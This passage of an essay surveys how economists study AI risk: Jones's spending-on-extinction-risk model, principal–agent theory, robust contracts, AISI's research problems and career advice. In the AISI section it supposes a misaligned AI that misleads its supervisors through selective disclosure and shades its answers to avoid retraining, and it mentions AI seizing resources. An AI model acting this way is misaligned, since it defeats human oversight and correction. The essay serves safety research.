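Their other main objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. If chips and algorithms stop improving, more compute will mean proportionally higher costs, and people may remain cheaper than machines for a long time. They cite ARC-AGI-2, where the best score was then 16 percent, as a task on which extra compute brought little progress. AI now solves nearly all of that test, but the objection about cost still holds, because a machine that can do a job may be too expensive to use.

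Restrepo finds no growth explosion because of the same assumption, that compute grows at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes. When machines also do science, output in his model grows faster than compute, but at a steady rate. The fixed rate of compute growth rules out the feedback in Korinek and Suh's version with automated research, where output pays for more machines, which speed up both production and research, and growth accelerates without limit.

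How AGI arrives also affects individual workers' wages. If compute is the limit, machines take over tasks gradually as automating them becomes affordable, and wages adjust smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate tasks, a discovery can suddenly eliminate the wage premium for a scarce skill.

### Charles Jones on spending against existential risk

None of these models includes the possibility that AI kills everyone. Charles Jones had studied that possibility in "The AI Dilemma" (2024), asking how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year. He found that they should accept fairly large risks if AI also reduces mortality. Extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer, but extra years of life can directly offset the years lost to extinction. In an invented example, if AI raised a person's remaining life from 40 years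 to 80, a 50 percent risk of immediate death would leave the expected number of years unchanged.

Charles Jones's chapter for the NBER volume, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), takes the development of AI as given. He starts from the value of a statistical life, the money value of preventing one expected death, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. US agencies use about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

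The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the risk completely. If money could not reduce the risk at all, the right amount to spend would be zero, however large the risk. Jones's formula for s, the share of income to spend, therefore has three factors:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ (delta) is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a life relative to consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, which give 1.8 percent.

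In his full calculation, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He also assumes that people care only about their own lives. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. The figure falls to 5.9 percent if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also value a future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

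These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In his baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million per life. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The spending lasts ten years, but V compares the value of life with one year's consumption. If V were measured against ten years' consumption, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending.

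Jones's broader argument can still hold after this correction if the risk is larger or the spending is more effective. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a 5 percent risk and the other assumptions unchanged, the corrected calculation gives about 8 percent of GDP a year. But the researchers' estimates are opinions that no one can check against past cases.

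There is even less evidence about what the money would achieve. Jones has no data on how much spending lowers the risk, so he tries almost the full range of possibilities. Spending might also increase the risk. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* notes that many people who work on reducing the risk accuse one another of making it worse.

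Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, her published comment on the chapter, agrees that society should invest much more but doubts that it will. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone but which engineers know much better how to stop. By her rough estimate, US spending on asteroid defense implies a value of about $0.75 million for an American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. The public supports asteroid defense, and only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey said NASA should not do it. Perhaps people do not see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths, or find very small probabilities hard to judge. The comparison shows what governments are willing to pay, which may be less than they should.

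Chevalier also notes that Jones does not say who would pay. A country that pays for AI safety research protects everyone, so other countries can let it pay. If rich countries instead restrict their own AI development, poorer countries that need the growth more may take greater risks and undo part of the benefit.

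## Economics as a route into AI safety work

Charles Jones treats safety research as something society can buy. Other economists argue that their profession could do some of this research, because alignment (making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values) resembles a problem economists have studied for decades.

A shareholder wants a manager to run a company well, but the manager has other aims too, and the shareholder cannot see everything the manager knows or does. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, with the shareholder as principal and the manager as agent. Someone who gives a task to a very capable AI is in much the same position as the shareholder. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, an online essay co-written by Tom Davidson, points to agency rents, an existing economic measure of what the principal loses. A commenter on the essay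 cautions that the models behind this measure are brittle and that AIs will probably be very different from people.

An AI that does exactly what its user wants can still harm others. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and races between AI developers create one. Suppose releasing a model a few months early earns a company $1 billion and adds a 1 percent chance of $500 billion in damage to the public. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society loses from the release, but the company gains unless it has to pay for the damage. The usual remedies are a tax or legal liability. These are harder to apply to AI races than to pollution, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction and there is no world government to tax a country that races ahead.

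In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal find this race at three levels: researchers hurry to advance their careers, companies hurry to release stronger models, and countries try to outdo one another. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at the same time called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead and still faces the danger from its rivals, so it has reason to want rules that bind everyone.

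### What the agenda asks and why Korinek thinks it urgent

The safety challenge in the draft agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues covers both weighing the benefits of TAI against its risks and what economists can contribute to aligning TAI with what society wants.

The draft's more detailed questions on safety are closer to ordinary economics. They include what incentives companies have to make their systems safe, how the cost of safety compares with the benefits of AI, and when a society should slow or halt development. Another is how to combine many people's preferences into something an AI could pursue. Economists have worked on that problem since the 1950s, and one of their best-known results is that no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They can therefore warn AI developers against looking for a perfect rule.

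In his NBER article, Korinek says he thinks economists may have only a handful of research projects left before machines write better papers than they do, so they should choose those projects carefully. He counts helping to align AI among the most valuable. He also suggests postponing some research until better AI tools exist. A question can wait if nobody needs the answer before a machine can supply it, but alignment is a poor candidate for waiting because people would have to trust the machine's answer about how to control it.

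The idea of recruiting economists is older than the agenda paper. In *Economics and AI Risk*, Siegmann (2023) proposed research on what she called AI controllability, including conflict between AI systems and the design of prediction markets.

### The UK AI Security Institute's research problems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has set out specific problems for economists in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. They include a set on information design, the study of what an informed party chooses to reveal.

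A standard example, from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, shows how someone can manipulate a listener without lying. A judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, chooses an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It implicates 60 percent of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly, but still convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

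A misaligned AI that reports on its own work could do the same to the people who supervise it. AISI's researchers ask whether restricting the form of the AI's messages would make it reveal more. They ask a similar question about debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. Unlike the prosecutor, an AI also has developers who can retrain it if they dislike its answers. If it knows this, it may answer in whatever way protects its current aims.

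AISI's problems on mechanism design concern the rules and rewards under which an agent acts. Most models in this field list everything the agent can do, but a future AI may have abilities that nobody expected. One problem is to determine whether training an AI to care only about the near future would make it less inclined to seek power, and how much less useful it would become. Another starts from a result about contracts.

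### A contract that works until the agent can do great harm

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows only some of the actions open to an agent. The principal sees the output but not the action, and judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to. Carroll proves that paying the agent a fixed share of output gives the principal the best worst-case result.

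Suppose the one known action yields 100 and costs the agent 25 in effort. With a 50 percent share, the agent gains 50 − 25 = 25 from it. The agent will switch to an unknown action only if the gain is at least 25 there too, so the agent's half of the expected output must be at least 25. The principal gets the other half, so also gets at least 25 in expectation.

For a share α, a known output y and a cost c, the formula is:

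guarantee = (1 − α) ÷ α × (α × y − c)

It gives 22.5 for a 40 percent share, 25 for 50 percent and 23.3 for 60 percent. The best share is √(c ÷ y), which is 50 percent here.

A bonus can look as good to the principal as a fixed share but guarantee much less. If the principal pays a flat 50 for any output of 60 or more, the agent still gains 25 from the known action. But the agent may also have a costless action that produces 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. The agent would prefer that action because it pays slightly more than 25 on average, while the principal would keep 10 when it succeeded, or about 5 on average. A fixed share prevents this because the agent can't earn more unless the principal does too.

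Carroll compares only contracts that don't involve randomization. Kambhampati (2022) shows in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that a principal can usually do even better by choosing at random among several fixed shares.

Both results depend on a limit to the damage, which Carroll's basic model sets by assuming that output never falls below zero. Without that limit, the agent could have a costless action that yields +120 or −1,000 with equal odds. If pay cannot be negative, the agent expects half of 120 half the time, or 30, and so prefers this action to the known one. The principal expects 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −470.

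Carroll's method can still produce a contract if the worst possible loss is known. The principal pays a share of the difference between the actual output and the worst possible output, so the agent earns nothing if it causes the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is −1,000, the best share is about 15 percent, and the agent no longer has a reason to take the gamble. But the agent now earns about 166 for work worth 100, and the best result the principal can guarantee is a loss of about 207. In this example, the guarantee becomes negative once the largest possible loss exceeds about 56, and a principal who cares only about the worst case should then leave the work undone.

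Few people would refuse every useful AI on those grounds, so AISI asks which mechanism is best for a principal who must give up some of the AI's usefulness to lower the chance of harm. Carroll also excludes agents who could gain a great deal from acting badly, for instance by stealing all the output. That is reasonable for most employees, but an AI seizing resources for its own ends is among the cases that worry safety researchers most.

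### Choosing what an AI may know

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study such a trade-off for an AI that is either fully aligned or fully misaligned. In their example, a hospital lets an AI choose which patients to treat. Each treated patient counts as +1 if they benefit and −1 if they do not. The hospital fixes how many patients are treated and controls what data the AI sees.

Suppose a hospital has 900 patients, 400 of whom would benefit from treatment, and lets an AI choose which 400 to treat. If the data identify exactly who would benefit, an aligned AI treats those patients and scores +400, while a misaligned AI treats 400 of the others and scores −400. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted data, any gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. A hospital that gives more weight to the worst case should therefore not let the AI choose.

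The hospital can do better by restricting the data in one direction. Suppose an AI can use the data to identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not to single out any group in which fewer than a third would. The hospital orders 150 treatments. An aligned AI finds 150 patients who all benefit, for a score of +150. At worst, a misaligned AI picks 50 patients who benefit and 100 who do not, for a score of −50. If the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8, the restricted data are worth +25, compared with −100 for unrestricted data with 400 treatments.

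In general, the AI's information should be lopsided. When treatment helps fewer than half of a group, the data can freely show who would benefit, but the hospital may need to limit how clearly the data show who would not. When treatment helps more than half, the reverse holds.

This would be hard to apply directly. The hospital has to choose data with precise limits on what they reveal, without knowing how the data relate to the outcome, and a very capable AI might infer more from them than the hospital expected. The model also limits the damage to −1 per patient, so it doesn't solve the problem of the −1,000. In the first version of the paper, *Friend or Foe* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang leave open what happens when an AI is only partly aligned or makes decisions repeatedly.

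### Advice on choosing a question

An economist who wants to work on safety still has to choose among many such problems. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, the 2026 guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends choosing a risk before a research question. It advises readers to work out their moral views first, then compare risks by how many people each would affect, how badly, how many others already work on it, and how easy it is to reduce. It then suggests asking people who work on the chosen risk what economic research would help them.

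The guide covers risks including misaligned AI, a gradual loss of human influence over society, and the concentration of power in a few hands, and it traces each one to economic causes. In one example, AI changes growth, growth changes inequality, and inequality changes how people vote. Votes influence how governments regulate AI, and regulation affects the race between companies. Every link is uncertain, so a paper about growth may do very little to reduce the risk at the end of the chain. It is sensible for economists to ask safety researchers early on whether a project would help.

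Joel Becker, who left academic economics and works with Cunningham at METR, is more impatient in *Economists, mobilize*. He asks how soon AI will be able to speed up AI research very sharply (timelines), how soon after that it might become superintelligent (takeoff), and what policy should follow. He considers applied studies of "yesterday's AI" much less important, and thinks jobs and the spread of AI through the economy are central topics only if they affect what the leading AI companies will be able to produce.

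The guide and Becker disagree most clearly about labor economics. The guide lists Manning and Aguirre's study of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs as existing work on the gradual loss of human influence. By Becker's standard, that study would be a side issue. They also differ in tone. The guide asks economists to enter the field carefully and humbly, while Becker wants them to recruit their colleagues loudly.

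Becker supports some studies of current AI. He wants randomized trials of how much it helps people with technical work, repeated surveys of technical workers, and expert-judged contests between people and AIs on open-ended tasks. These could help show how fast AI is taking over AI research. An economist who followed the guide and asked METR what it needed might well get the same list.

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, suggests another gap in economists' research, the balance between attack and defense. AI could help both hackers and the people who protect computers, and it isn't obvious which side gains more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later. Economists have the tools to study this balance, but Cunningham has seen very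 little interest from them.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies have begun to publish data on Becker's first question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how coding agents were changing the company's research. Without help, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

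These figures do not show that research is moving nearly twice as fast. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rate can rise because they have learned what agents do well. If people still have to write most of the difficult code, that work may also limit the pace of research overall, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that it had found no significant speedup in its overall AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster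 Gemini releases* (2026).

Becker's question is about progress, which Google DeepMind's index measures, whereas OpenAI's percentages measure tasks. Economists could help by working out how progress depends on tasks, much as they already do for firms and whole economies. They would need data from inside the companies, and Becker lists deciding which data to ask for as a separate project.

### Grants and jobs

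The largest fund that has invited economists to work on alignment is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI started in 2025 with governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing power and advice from AISI's staff. Economists competed with researchers from many other disciplines. Applications are closed, and AISI is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

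AI companies and evaluators also hire economists, such as Korinek at Anthropic and Cunningham at METR. Economists at AI companies do not necessarily work on safety. One advertisement for a *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research* lists macroeconomic models, forecasts of GDP and unemployment, and reports on AI use, but nothing about alignment. Economists at AI companies may see data that outsiders can't, but they also depend for their salaries on a company whose risks they may be studying.

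### Objections to the move

Academic economists need publications, and according to the guide, papers about existential catastrophe will probably be hard to publish. Economists like to study trade-offs, and an outcome bad enough to outweigh everything else leaves little to trade off. *Friend or Foe* suggests a way around this by turning misalignment into a choice between two payoffs, which theorists can analyze with familiar tools. Doing so required leaving out catastrophe. A young economist who follows this example may publish more easily but end up further from the risk that motivated the work.

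Economists may also worry about their reputation. Becker thinks the work is worth doing even if colleagues take you for a crank, because the possible benefits are large and those colleagues will soon change their minds. He says that tenured professors at leading departments agree with him in private, and hopes that each one who speaks up will make it easier for the next. That has partly happened. Some participants at the 2025 NBER conference were reluctant to discuss future AI, but ten months later, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, sixteen Nobel laureates, including Acemoglu, had signed "We Must Act Now." However, the statement is about AI's effect on the economy, so it does less to protect the reputation of someone who works on extinction.

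A further objection is that economists forecast badly. The guide concedes that their record is mixed. Cunningham adds that most academic forecasts of AI's effects assume AI will not improve, and that he knows of only two concrete economic forecasts for AGI. One is Korinek and Suh's. The other, from the research group Epoch AI, puts full automation in 2034, by which time world output has already grown tenfold. The objection is serious for work on timelines and takeoff, which is largely forecasting, but it matters much less for Carroll's kind of theory, which studies what a principal can guarantee without a forecast.

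According to the guide, some economists will probably reduce the risks of AI while others make them worse. A convincing estimate of the profits from reaching TAI first could intensify the race, and a better measure of how AI speeds up research would help companies that want to speed it up further. A good method for using an untrustworthy AI could lead a company to deploy one it would otherwise have kept switched off.
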